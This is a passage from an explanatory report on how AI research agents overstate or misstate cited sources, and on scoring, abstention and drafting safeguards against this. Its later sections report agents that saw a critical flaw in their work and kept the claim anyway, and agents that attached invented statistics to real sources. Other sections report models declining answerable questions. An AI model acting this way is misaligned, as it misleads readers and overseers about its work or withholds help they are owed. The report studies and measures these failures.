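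No one seems to have directly replicated the test of prompts, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. *Generics in science communication*, a later paper, studied how people and models interpret broad claims but didn't repeat that test. In its results, models rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, which might explain why models write so many sweeping ones.

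### Scoring how far conclusions outrun the evidence

More recently, Singha Roy and colleagues studied whole research reports. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For example, an agent might combine separate findings into a claim that no study tested, or extend a result beyond the conditions in which it held.

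Their scoring method, SmoothScore, starts with a model that picks out a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. The software then goes through the full text of every document the report cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. After it has grouped this evidence by topic, GPT-5 decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful:

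1. No change. The conclusion is a fair compression of the evidence.
2. Add a caveat. The main message stays the same.
3. Revise. The direction holds, but the scope, comparison or confidence has to change.
4. Recast. The conclusion has to become much narrower or openly mixed.
5. Replace. The evidence doesn't support the main message at all.

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. The claim that amber glasses help nurses sleep longer would probably score at least 3.

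Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions by hand without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58 percent of the time and were within one point 96 percent of the time. GPT-5 agreed about as well with one of them, giving the same score 56 percent of the time and coming within one point 93 percent of the time. But that researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the conclusions that GPT-5 had flagged as materially overstated, so the shares below may be too high.

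Scores also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher scores than GPT-5 and matched the human scorer exactly only 27 and 19 percent of the time, respectively. The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores. All the judges ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order, but GPT-5 exaggerated the distance between them, putting Google's Gemini agent 1.33 points above OpenAI's Luna 5.6 when the human scorer put it 0.75 above.

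The table gives results for 65 questions about AI research. QUEST and DR Tulu are openly available research agents.

| System | Main conclusions materially overstated | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 0.9% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | Unknown |

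Luna and Sol opened more pages than the Claude models and overstated fewer conclusions. The Claude models did not have the advantage here that they had in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, although the two studies measured different things.

Luna's searches returned short excerpts, and the logs show when it opened a page. The Claude models' search results are encrypted, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much text they contained. The 2.3 percent for Sonnet 5 counts only the pages it fetched in full, so it may have seen much more text.

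QUEST opened nearly three-quarters of its cited pages and still overstated more than half of its conclusions. A separate model read the pages and gave QUEST only extracts chosen to suit what it was looking for. Selecting extracts this way can easily leave out the source's qualifications.

### Instructions, full documents, or both

To find out what reduces overstatement, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions. They varied two things. The agent either searched the web as before or received the full text of the documents that its original report had cited, with search turned off. It also worked either from the ordinary prompt or from one with added instructions:

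- State the conditions in which a result held, and don't generalize beyond them.
- Point out where sources disagree.
- Don't combine findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish.
- Avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly warrant it.
- If the sources don't support a conclusion, tell the reader.

| Agent | Material supplied | Added instructions | Report length | Mean score | Materially overstated |
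|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 5.6 | Web search | No | 1.0× | 1.95 | 29.4% |
| Luna 5.6 | Web search | Yes | 1.0× | 1.88 | 25.7% |
| Luna 5.6 | Full documents | No | 1.6× | 1.80 | 23.4% |
| Luna 5.6 | Full documents | Yes | 1.4× | 1.52 | 12.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | Web search | No | 1.0× | 2.54 | 60.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | Web search | Yes | 1.1× | 2.23 | 44.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | Full documents | No | 1.2× | 2.38 | 50.7% |
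| Sonnet 5 | Full documents | Yes | 1.3× | 1.78 | 25.1% |

The documents and the instructions together cut the share of materially overstated conclusions by more than half for both agents. For Luna, the instructions alone cut it by about 4 percentage points, the documents alone by 6, and the two together by 17. For Sonnet 5, the instructions alone cut it by 17 points and the two together by 36.

This is probably because the full text and the instructions complement each other. An agent that has seen only a snippet can't state a result's conditions if the snippet omits them. An agent with the full text may still leave them out unless the prompt asks for them. Sonnet 5 may have gained more from the instructions alone because its search results contained more text, though the encryption makes this impossible to check.

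One question asked how hospitals could train AI models together without sharing patient data. Luna recommended the same layered safeguards whether it worked from web search or from the documents, and scored 3 both times. When given both the documents and the instructions, it kept the recommendation but added that the sources didn't support a claim that these safeguards remove the technical or legal barriers, and it scored 1. The researchers picked this example by hand to show a change they noticed in many of the improved reports, which kept their main message and stated its limits alongside it.

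The agents improved without drawing far fewer conclusions. The number of main conclusions fell by about a tenth, from 416 to 378 for Luna and from 407 to 367 for Sonnet 5, but the number that scored 1 or 2 rose from about 294 to 332 for Luna and from 159 to 275 for Sonnet 5. This is only a rough check on coverage, because the scoring method includes just a handful of conclusions per report and would miss the loss of smaller points.

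Another experiment suggests that the documents make reports more useful as well as more careful. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the agents their own drafts to revise, and GPT-5 graded the results against checklists written by experts. With the full cited documents, Luna's score rose by 4.1 points from 68.3, and Sonnet 5's by 9.7 from 64.4. Without them, revision made the reports at least one and a half times as long but added only 0.4 and 1.1 points, respectively, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Revising with the documents used about 117,000 tokens of them for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5, and it made the reports more than twice as long as the drafts.

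None of this tests whether agents word their claims to match what they read. The instructions asked for conclusions that fit the evidence, but didn't ask agents to state how much of each source they had read. The scoring couldn't have rewarded such a statement either. When the software extracts a conclusion, it removes phrases such as "according to" and "studies show," and it would probably remove "the abstract reports" too. If so, a claim attributed to an abstract would receive the same score as the same claim without the attribution.

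The study is still relevant to an agent that can read only abstracts, because that agent is in a similar position to the agents given web search and the added instructions. In that condition, Luna materially overstated 26 percent of conclusions and Sonnet 5 materially overstated 44 percent. Those agents could have opened more pages, so an agent limited to abstracts might do worse.

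## Declining to describe what was not read

Careful wording helps only when the agent has text that bears on the claim. The abstract of the nurses' trial doesn't mention side effects, so no verb or attribution would justify a claim about them. The agent should abstain, which means declining to make a claim about a source because the text the agent obtained doesn't support the claim.

### How much to leave out

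An agent can abstain at three levels of detail. It can omit a source entirely, such as a paper it knows only by title. It can keep the source but omit one kind of claim, such as anything about the paper's methods. Or it can make a less specific claim, such as writing that nurses slept longer without saying by how much, because the number is illegible in a scanned page.

An agent can avoid describing papers it can't open by omitting them all, but this is crude because its conclusions then lean toward open-access research. It can instead list them as unread. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* prints a prompt that tells agents to add relevant works to their collection even when they find no lawful full text. The agents must mark each one as unretrieved and unread, and include it in a report of missing sources so that a person can supply copies. The prompt comes from a working project, not an experiment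 on misrepresentation.

If *ReviewPilot* can't retrieve a paper, researchers can let it fill in fields from the abstract, but it accepts a value only if it comes with a quote that its software can locate. It marks the remaining fields unavailable and keeps these entries separate from those based on full papers. In two trial reviews, the system failed to retrieve 336 of 1,705 papers on biomedicine and 153 of 980 on human-computer interaction. Its developers haven't separately validated the entries based on abstracts.

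*PARNESS* instead fills gaps with material from related papers it has already indexed. The argument for this is that a senior researcher can roughly infer a paper's body from its abstract. Such inferences are useful for deciding what to read next but are a poor basis for a claim. If most trials of tinted glasses measured sleep with a wrist sensor, the agent might write that Marlow and Okafor's nurses wore one too.

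### From a claim to a decision

An algorithm can choose between these options. It takes a claim, its type, the source's access level and the saved text, and returns one of five decisions: assert, attribute, generalize, retrieve more or decline. The steps are a judgment based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Check the type of claim. A claim that something is absent, such as "the trial reported no side effects," requires the full text. If the agent has less than that, it goes to step 4.
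2. Look for support. The agent searches the saved text for a sentence that states the claim or necessarily implies it. If there is none, it goes to step 4.
3. Assert or attribute. If the support comes from the body of the paper, the agent asserts the claim and credits the authors. It can also assert what a paper is about at any access level, once the identity check has passed. It attributes any other claim to the abstract, excerpt or secondary source that supports it. If the report's conclusion depends on such a claim, the agent tries step 4 first and uses the attributed version only if that fails.
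4. Retrieve more. If the budget allows and the agent hasn't already exhausted the search, it looks for a fuller copy. If it finds one, it returns to step 1.
5. Generalize. The agent looks for a less specific version of the claim that would pass steps 1 and 2. If that version still tells the reader something useful, the agent attributes it.
6. Decline. The agent leaves the claim out and logs the reason. If readers might take silence for an answer, it adds that the text it obtained doesn't cover the point.

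Telling the reader what a report leaves out matters most for harms, because a report that covers a drug's benefits but not its side effects can leave the impression that the drug has none. Munin, the research assistant from Leipzig, keeps a list of sub-questions for its longer reports and marks each as open, resolved or unresolvable, so it can tell the user which ones it failed to answer.

Suppose an agent has only the abstract of the nurses' trial because it couldn't find the full text. Its draft contains five claims, some of them guesses based on what such trials are usually like.

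| Claim in the draft | What the abstract contains | Decision | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial tested amber glasses in night-shift nurses | The same | Assert | Marlow and Okafor tested amber glasses in night-shift nurses. |
| Nurses with amber glasses slept 23 minutes longer | The figure, for four weeks | Attribute | The abstract reports that nurses with amber glasses slept 23 minutes longer per day after four weeks. |
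| A computer-generated list determined who got which glasses | Random assignment, with no method | Generalize | The abstract describes random assignment. |
| The gain lasted | Nothing after week four | Retrieve more, then decline | The abstract gives no result beyond four weeks. |
| The glasses had no side effects | Nothing | Retrieve more, then decline | The abstract doesn't mention side effects. |

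The fourth row shows the value of the procedure. The agent still doesn't know that the effect had vanished by week twelve, but its reader learns that the question is open.

The second step is the hardest to carry out, because the agent needs a reliable way to tell whether a text supports a claim.

### Models that answer without enough evidence

The simplest method is to let the writing model decide when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no proper answer. Some of these were math or science problems with necessary information deleted, which resembles asking about a paper's methods when the model has only the abstract. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were on average 24 percent worse at abstaining than the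 versions without it. They sometimes gave a definite answer even when their reasoning included doubts.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But later tests on other models show related problems.

Giving a model text that lacks the answer can be worse than giving it no text. According to Chen, Hua and Xiao in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), *Sufficient Context*, a 2025 paper by Joren and colleagues, reports that wrong answers rose from 10.2 percent with no text to 66.1 percent with insufficient text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that a model may also answer correctly from memory when the text is insufficient. That counts as a success in a short quiz, but in a cited report it produces a true sentence linked to a source that doesn't support it.

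Chen, Hua and Xiao gave 12 open models 300 questions with documents that contained the answer and 300 with documents that didn't. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the answer was missing. The table gives half of the results.

| Model | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Refused when the documents contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
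| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The models that seldom refused an answerable question also answered most of the unanswerable ones. All 12 are small by current standards, so a frontier model would probably do better on both counts. Still, telling these models to abstain clearly didn't teach them to recognize missing evidence.

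Alternatively, separate software can assess the evidence before the writing model sees it. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a scorer called RINSE that combines three signals: whether the documents cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the documents as sufficient when it reads them together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 84 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a frontier model asked directly and 50 percent for guessing. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, so an agent could run it on every claim and retrieve more text when the score is low, but it makes too many mistakes to be the final check on whether the evidence is sufficient.

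Training can also help. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) describes models trained on the same questions with supporting text, conflicting text and no supporting text. The models learned to abstain when a search had missed the answer, with no significant loss of accuracy on questions that the text did support. The paper leaves open whether this works when the evidence is only partly relevant, as an abstract usually is.

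*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests three small models on the same questions with different kinds of text. Instructions to abstain helped, but in all 30 combinations of model, question set and instruction, the models abstained far less when the text was misleading than when it was missing. *RefusalBench*, which *MuninAI* summarizes, tests for similar weaknesses by damaging passages in six ways, such as making them contradictory or removing the key fact, and checking whether the model detects the problem.

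The algorithm offers limited protection against spin. When an abstract exaggerates a result, step 2 finds a sentence that supports the exaggerated claim, so the agent never reaches the step where it would decline. The agent still needs the separate safeguards for overstated abstracts, such as reading the body before relying on a trial's main result.

How often a model abstains also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the model Gemma abstained on inconclusive evidence 32 percentage points less often when a previous reply had confidently stated an answer. An agent that checks its own confident draft is in much the same position.

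### A supporting sentence or no answer

Munin relies less on the model's judgment. Its reading agent must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or return "not found." Software can then check whether the quoted sentence appears in the paper, which is much easier than checking whether a paraphrase is fair. ReviewPilot runs such a check, searching the paper for each quotation and labeling the field "verified" if it finds at least one.

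A genuine quotation makes an answer look more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that it's correct. Munin's developers found that the reading agent misinterpreted a real sentence in about 9 percent of its positive answers. *MuninAI* doesn't break these errors down by type, but a hypothetical example would be quoting "slept 23 minutes longer per day" and reporting a gain of 23 percent.

The requirement also applies only to the reading agent. When that agent returns "not found," the model that writes the final answer can still give one. The requirement's value therefore depends on how the whole system behaves when it lacks a source, which Munin's developers tested in two ways.

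### Invented papers and missing papers

The first test used 100 references to papers that don't exist. Eighty were made-up DOIs, which the developers checked against Crossref, the registry that issues most scholarly DOIs. The other 20 described imaginary papers by title and claim. Munin had full access to the web. It was supposed to report that it couldn't find the paper, and the developers checked whether it offered a DOI from the local collection instead.

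The developers ran the test with three open models. Munin correctly refused 98 times with Alibaba's Qwen3.6, 100 times with Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and at least 72 times with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The last figure is a minimum because gpt-oss-20b often ended its turn without writing anything. By the developers' count, none of the 300 responses contained a fabricated local citation.

That result is good but slightly less certain than it sounds. The scoring looked for a phrase that marks a refusal, so a response that declined and then described the wrong paper would have passed. Of Qwen3.8's 100 refusals, 13 also cited a real paper from the collection, and the developers read only four of these to see whether Munin had offered the paper as related work or as the answer.

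The second test is closer to the problem of an unread source. The developers took 50 biology questions, each of which depended on a single paper, and asked Munin each one twice, first with the source papers in its collection and then with all 49 removed (two questions shared a paper), including the passages stored in a separate index. They turned off outside access so that Munin couldn't find the papers elsewhere.

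| | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper present: correct | 32 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Paper present: abstained | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Paper removed: abstained | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Questions correct at first: abstained after removal | 28 of 32 (88%) | 24 of 27 (89%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Questions correct at first: still correct | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions correct at first: now wrong | 3 | 1 | 0 |

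The scoring left two of gpt-oss-20b's 20 questions unclassified. The answers that stayed correct came from other papers in the collection or from the model's memory. With so few questions, the differences between models mean little. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for Qwen3.8's 89 percent runs from 78 to 100 percent.

An earlier version of Munin correctly abstained on only 20 percent of missing papers. That rose to 67 percent after an upgrade that added an explicit check for papers outside the collection. Other parts of the upgrade may have contributed, but this is one of the few before-and-after comparisons of a system that abstains about missing sources.

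The papers in both tests are entirely absent, so the tests come closest to measuring whether an agent omits a source it hasn't read. They don't show whether an agent that has only the abstract will describe the result and leave out the methods. That is probably harder, because the abstract gives the model something to extrapolate from.

### What declining costs

The table of missing papers also shows over-abstention. Even when the right paper was in the collection, Munin abstained on 30 to 42 percent of the questions, depending on the model. Qwen3.8 got only two questions wrong but abstained on 21.

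A developer needs to know both the coverage and the error rate among answers to judge whether abstention is worthwhile, because a system can easily improve either one by worsening the other.

Munin's largest experiment, with 199 biology questions whose source papers were all in the collection, makes it possible to calculate both. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No usable answer | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
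|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81 | 87 | 6 | 25 | 84% | 52% |
| Munin, outside access off | 96 | 20 | 76 | 7 | 58% | 17% |
| Munin, outside access on | 112 | 13 | 68 | 6 | 63% | 10% |

Alone, the model answered 168 of the 199 questions (84 percent) and got 87 of those wrong, an error rate of 52 percent. In Munin, with outside access off, it answered 116 (58 percent) and got 20 wrong, an error rate of 17 percent. Correct answers rose from 81 to 96, although that increase could be due to chance. For this model, Munin mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions, which is better for almost any reader.

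The developers also tried a simple method, which had a much worse trade-off. The software gave the model the five best-matching documents from the collection, mostly abstracts, and asked for an answer. With this method, Qwen3.6 abstained on 75 percent of the questions.

| Qwen3.6 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No usable answer | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
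| Model alone | 67 | 79 | 45 | 8 | 73% | 54% |
| Five retrieved documents | 25 | 25 | 149 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Munin, outside access on | 173 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

With five documents, the model answered two-thirds fewer questions, and its answers were barely more reliable than before. Whether this more cautious version is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model alone scores 67 − 79 = −12 and the cautious version scores 25 − 25 = 0. If it does half as much harm, the model alone scores about 28 and the cautious version about 13. The two scores are equal when a wrong answer does about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Writers of a cited report have a further reason to prefer the cautious version, because the model alone had no source for any of its 67 correct answers.

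These results also conflict with those in *Sufficient Context*, where insufficient text led to more wrong answers. Here, five mostly unhelpful documents reduced wrong answers from 79 to 25. The models and instructions differed, so it's hard to tell which result a new agent would resemble. A developer should test for both overconfidence and excessive caution.

### Why agents decline too often

Over-abstention has several causes, and the easiest to fix may be a search that ends too early. With outside access off, Qwen3.8 left 55 of the 199 questions unanswered. When the developers turned access back on, it answered 41 of those correctly. Qwen3.6 correctly answered 34 of the 49 it had left unanswered. Since the collection already held every source paper, the outside search was making up for Munin's failure to find or use what it had. Outside access raised Qwen3.6's average time per question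 from 54 to 67 seconds. These results support having the algorithm retrieve more before it declines.

The benefit of web access depends on whether the model uses it. The model gpt-oss-20b searched the web on 17 of the 199 questions, and its abstentions fell only from 76 to 68.

The answer can also be lost before a paper's text reaches the model. An early version of Munin summarized passages and dropped the numbers, which caused more abstentions but not more errors. The model was right to decline given what it had received, and pushing it to answer more often would only have produced guesses.

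Models sometimes decline to answer even when the retrieved text contains the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traced each failed response of several question-answering systems back to the text they had retrieved. In pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions on questions that the retrieved text answered. Developers can diagnose research agents the same way if they have an access record, since it contains the text that the model received. If the record includes the supporting sentence, the developer should adjust the model or its instructions; otherwise, the problem is in the search.

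All of these experiments used short factual questions, and Munin's were multiple choice. An agent asked to write a report isn't given a fixed list of questions. It decides which claims to make, so there is no obvious total from which to calculate coverage, and the report doesn't show which claims the agent left out.

One solution is to fix the list in advance. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026), a test of how well systems find information about African businesses, uses a set of fields for each company. It measures what share of the answerable fields a system fills with a supported claim, what share of the fields it leaves empty are unanswerable, and what share of the unanswerable fields it leaves empty. It counts claims separately if their cited pages are unreachable, so sites that block software don't affect the score. A similar test for research agents could use the sample, main result, methods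 and harms as the fields for each paper, then vary how much of the paper the agent receives.

Until someone runs such a test, it is uncertain how much information a report loses by limiting its claims to abstracts. As a rough indication from one specialized task, *Affinage* extracted about 14 percent fewer findings from abstracts than from full papers. The loss would be much larger for a report on trial methods or side effects, which abstracts mostly omit.

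### Making a claim less specific

An agent can often avoid choosing between a risky claim and no claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a method called Selective Abstraction, which replaces a doubtful detail with a vaguer statement that is more likely to be true. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into single claims. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains separate claims about nationality, profession and date of birth.
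3. It rates its confidence in each claim. If the rating is below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "born in July 1897" and "born in 1897," and rates those too. The software keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none passes.
4. The model combines the surviving claims into a new text.

To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information a vague claim retains. They compared the number of people (or other things of the same type) that fit the claim with the total number:

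information = 1 − log(number that fit) ÷ log(total number)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70 percent of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

The researchers tested Selective Abstraction with five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 open-ended questions on other subjects. A program checked the claims against Wikipedia. The main score combined the error rates at different levels of retained information. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, Selective Abstraction lowered that score by an average of 21 percent on the biographies and 13 percent on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36 percent, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. People and model judges also generally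 preferred the revised answers to the originals.

Working claim by claim seems to reduce errors. When Goren and colleagues instead instructed the models to match their level of detail to their confidence while writing, the error rate was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on the other questions than with their claim-by-claim method, at the same level of retained information. Their method also beat a simpler one in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim without first producing a graded series, though by only 7 to 8 percent on average.

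The method relies on the model's stated confidence and was tested on facts about the world, not descriptions of cited sources. A model could be very confident about a detail of the nurses' trial that it never read. A research agent should therefore replace the confidence rating with the test in step 2 of the algorithm and keep the most specific version that the saved text supports, although this combination is untested.

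The software should accept a vaguer version of a claim only if it follows from the original, because a less specific claim can be a stronger one. "Nurses with amber glasses slept longer after four weeks" can safely replace "slept 23 minutes longer after four weeks," since it must be true if the original is. "Shift workers with amber glasses sleep longer" is vaguer still, but it extends the result to people the trial didn't study. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often widen claims in this way when they summarize research, so an instruction to be less specific could encourage the error it was meant to prevent.

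## Keeping the rules through drafting

Even when an agent correctly identifies a source as only an abstract, the report may still describe the paper as if someone had read the whole paper. This happens easily when one model reads the source and another writes about it, because the second model has only what the first passed on.

### How access information disappears

Suppose a reading agent opens the journal page for the nurses' trial and gets only the abstract. It writes a note: "Amber glasses, 23 more minutes of sleep per day after four weeks (Marlow and Okafor, 2024)." The note is accurate but omits that the agent read only the abstract. A second agent combines the note with notes on four other trials, and a third writes that Marlow and Okafor "found" the gain. Each agent was faithful to what it received, but only the first could have followed the rule for abstracts.

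*MuninAI* lists three steps at which a long report can drift from its sources: from quote to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. Munin's notes therefore have separate fields for the claim, value, unit, supporting quote, reference and sub-question, and the writing model works from the original quotes. Its agents also pass on the reading depth with their results.

Nobody seems to have measured how often access information gets lost this way, but *Who is the Agent to Blame?* measured the loss of citations, which pass through the same steps. It covers three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and a smaller project called TrajectoryKit. In each, some agents search and summarize, others write research notes, and a final agent assembles the report. The researchers ran 20 research questions through each system and sampled up to ten sentences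 per type of agent for each question.

A judging model, GPT-5 mini, compared each sentence only with the material that the agent had received. It looked for four errors:

- Hallucination: the material doesn't support the sentence.
- Uncited input: the sentence depends on material that arrived without a citation.
- Uncited output: the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

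The table shows how much of the sampled output contained an error. For extracted passages, the only possible error was losing context the passage needed.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract passages from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | n/a |
| Summarize search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Write the first draft | n/a | 61.6% | n/a |
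| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made relatively few errors when they handled one page at a time. AI-Q's search summaries were much worse than the other two systems', at least partly because each covered several pages. Model choice probably matters too. AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest models for the final report, while TrajectoryKit runs the small gpt-oss-20b throughout.

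Citations supported 59 percent of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's finished reports, 29 percent in MS-Agent's and 7 percent in TrajectoryKit's. The researchers traced 85 percent of AI-Q's failures to the agent that assembles the report. Most of that agent's errors involved citations, and about 30 percent were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source.

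The tracing method tends to attribute errors to the last agent. It works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent it finds that made an error, even if an earlier agent also made one. The judging model can also be wrong. Its labels matched human annotators' labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

Access levels could be lost or mismatched during drafting, as citations were in two examples. In one, a research note cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders, and the final agent paraphrased the note without the citation. In the other, the final agent took figures on central bank reserves from one World Bank document and credited them to another. If the software had looked up the access level for those figures, it would have found the level of the wrong document.

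The study would not have caught the error in the nurses' trial, because it assumes that each agent's input is sound, and "Marlow and Okafor found" would have counted as a faithful version of the note. But if agents often lose citations, which these systems are designed to preserve, they would probably also lose a remark that a finding came from an abstract.

It is therefore safer for the software to track the access level than for the agents to carry it in their prose. The software can store the level in the access record, display it beside each quotation it passes to a model, and look it up again when the draft is finished. AI-Q's final agent can already request a numbered list of sources with their titles and addresses, and adding an access level for each would be a small change. The draft still has to keep the source identifiers, though, and MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's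 internal notes instead of the sources those notes came from.

### Telling the model

The easiest way to enforce a rule is to put it in the model's instructions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* tested this by telling AI-Q's final agent not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent, and the share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 87.6 to 91.0 percent. A rating of the reports' overall quality didn't change.

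In a separate test, the researchers replaced the research notes with the original search snippets. The first measure improved by the same amount as before, and the second improved more, to 94.1 percent. The standard errors on the first measure are 3 to 4 points, so its gain in both tests could be due to chance. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that instructions helped, especially when the agent had the full documents.

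Much more detailed instructions appear in a paper by Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, a method that improves an agent and its grader together. One of the agents answers financial questions from web research. Its instructions include several rules close to the ones described here:

- List the figures the answer needs before searching.
- Keep a ledger that pairs each figure with a retrieved page that contains it.
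- Never cite a page that failed to load, or one known only from the search results.
- Don't write that all figures are confirmed unless every important one is in the ledger.
- Before calling a figure unverified, look again through the pages already retrieved.

The last rule guards against excessive caution, which a rule against unread sources could otherwise encourage.

A model, not a person, wrote these instructions. The agent and its grader both started with an empty prompt. In each round, the agent answered a batch of questions from a set of 20, the grader scored and criticized the answers, and a third agent used the results to revise one of the two prompts. This third agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, also had instructions to search the web for current practice before adding a rule. The rules therefore combine the model's diagnosis of what went wrong in those answers with any advice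 it found online.

With the finished prompt, the agent's average score on 100 new questions rose from 92.8 to 96.5 out of 100. But Gao and colleagues measured the effect of the whole prompt, which also covers calculations, layout and proofreading. Their other experiments changed the training procedure or the starting prompts, and none tested the prompt without its sourcing rules. The score also averaged a model's ratings of up to seven qualities, including clarity and depth as well as citations and grounding in evidence.

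That score seems to depend only weakly on sourcing. In a comparison of starting prompts, one that told the agent to base its answers on retrieved data and include references averaged 93.3, while one that told it to speculate where the record was thin and leave references out averaged 91.1. Either the agent largely ignored the bad advice or the judge didn't penalize the results much. Either way, a rise of 3.7 points is weak evidence that the agent misrepresents its sources less often.

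The grader's learned instructions are also more lenient than the agent's. If an answer cites the right company filing but the stored copy is empty or cut off, the grader treats this as a small fault as long as the figure is plausible and the calculations work. The stored copies were often incomplete, which is a practical reason for the leniency. But a developer who wants agents to cite only what they read shouldn't use a grader that partly excuses citing unread text.

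### Building limits into the software

Software can make some violations impossible. *MuninAI* reports an attempt to control the number of tool calls per answer. Two changes to the instructions failed. After one, the median rose from 10.5 to 20.5 calls with no gain in accuracy, and the effect of the other reversed within two runs. The developers then set a limit of 30 calls in the code. The highest count fell from 43 to 31, and the share of statements supported by the retrieved text hardly changed.

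The developers concluded that they should enforce all such limits in code. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the instruction that doubled the number of calls had encouraged more thorough research, and an agent that searched more was following it. The case also concerns tool calls, which software can count exactly, unlike exaggerated claims about sources.

Code can still enforce part of the design. When the developers turned off Munin's internet access, the models kept trying to search the web, and the software blocked every attempt. When Munin extracts a table of data from a paper, the writing model receives only five sample rows and a pointer to the stored data, so it can't miscopy the other rows.

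The software can generate each access label from the record, so the writing model cannot label an abstract as a full text. It can also block a report that cites a source with no record. Neither measure prevents the model from writing "nurses and other shift workers" when the abstract mentions only nurses. Catching that kind of error requires checking the draft.

### Checking the draft

Munin runs three audits after it writes an answer. They flag any link, any cited paper, and any surname in a citation like "Smith et al." that appears in no tool result. The surname has to match a whole word, because "Li" would otherwise match "Library." The audits need no language model, and they attach a warning to the stored answer without rewriting it.

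These audits can catch an invented source but not an overstated claim about a real one. If "Marlow" appears in a search snippet, the surname audit passes every sentence about Marlow's trial, including false ones. A common surname such as Wang could pass because an unrelated Wang appeared in the same search.

Another option is to ask the writing agent to review its own draft. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They had eight combinations of models and software each carry out 100 research tasks, from forming a hypothesis to writing and reviewing a report. In 82.5 percent of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its review but left the conclusion unchanged. One agent, forecasting the energy needed for heating and cooling, recognized that its comparison method was broken. It didn't make the one-line repair,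 and still opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that comparison.

Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in these systems required the report to change in response to a review. They suggest that software could refuse to accept a report until the agent has fixed either the result or the claim, though they didn't test this. A draft check also needs to be able to reject a draft, because a warning that can be ignored may achieve little.

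The reviewer also needs access to the evidence. In 60.5 percent of the runs, the report included claims that nothing in the run supported, which a reader couldn't have known from the report alone. Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 runs. One judge received only the transcript and caught 64 percent of the failures that the experts marked. The other could also open the code, logs and data, and caught 81 percent. It followed a more detailed procedure too, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. These agents ran experiments as well as searches, so the rates don't apply directly to literature reports.

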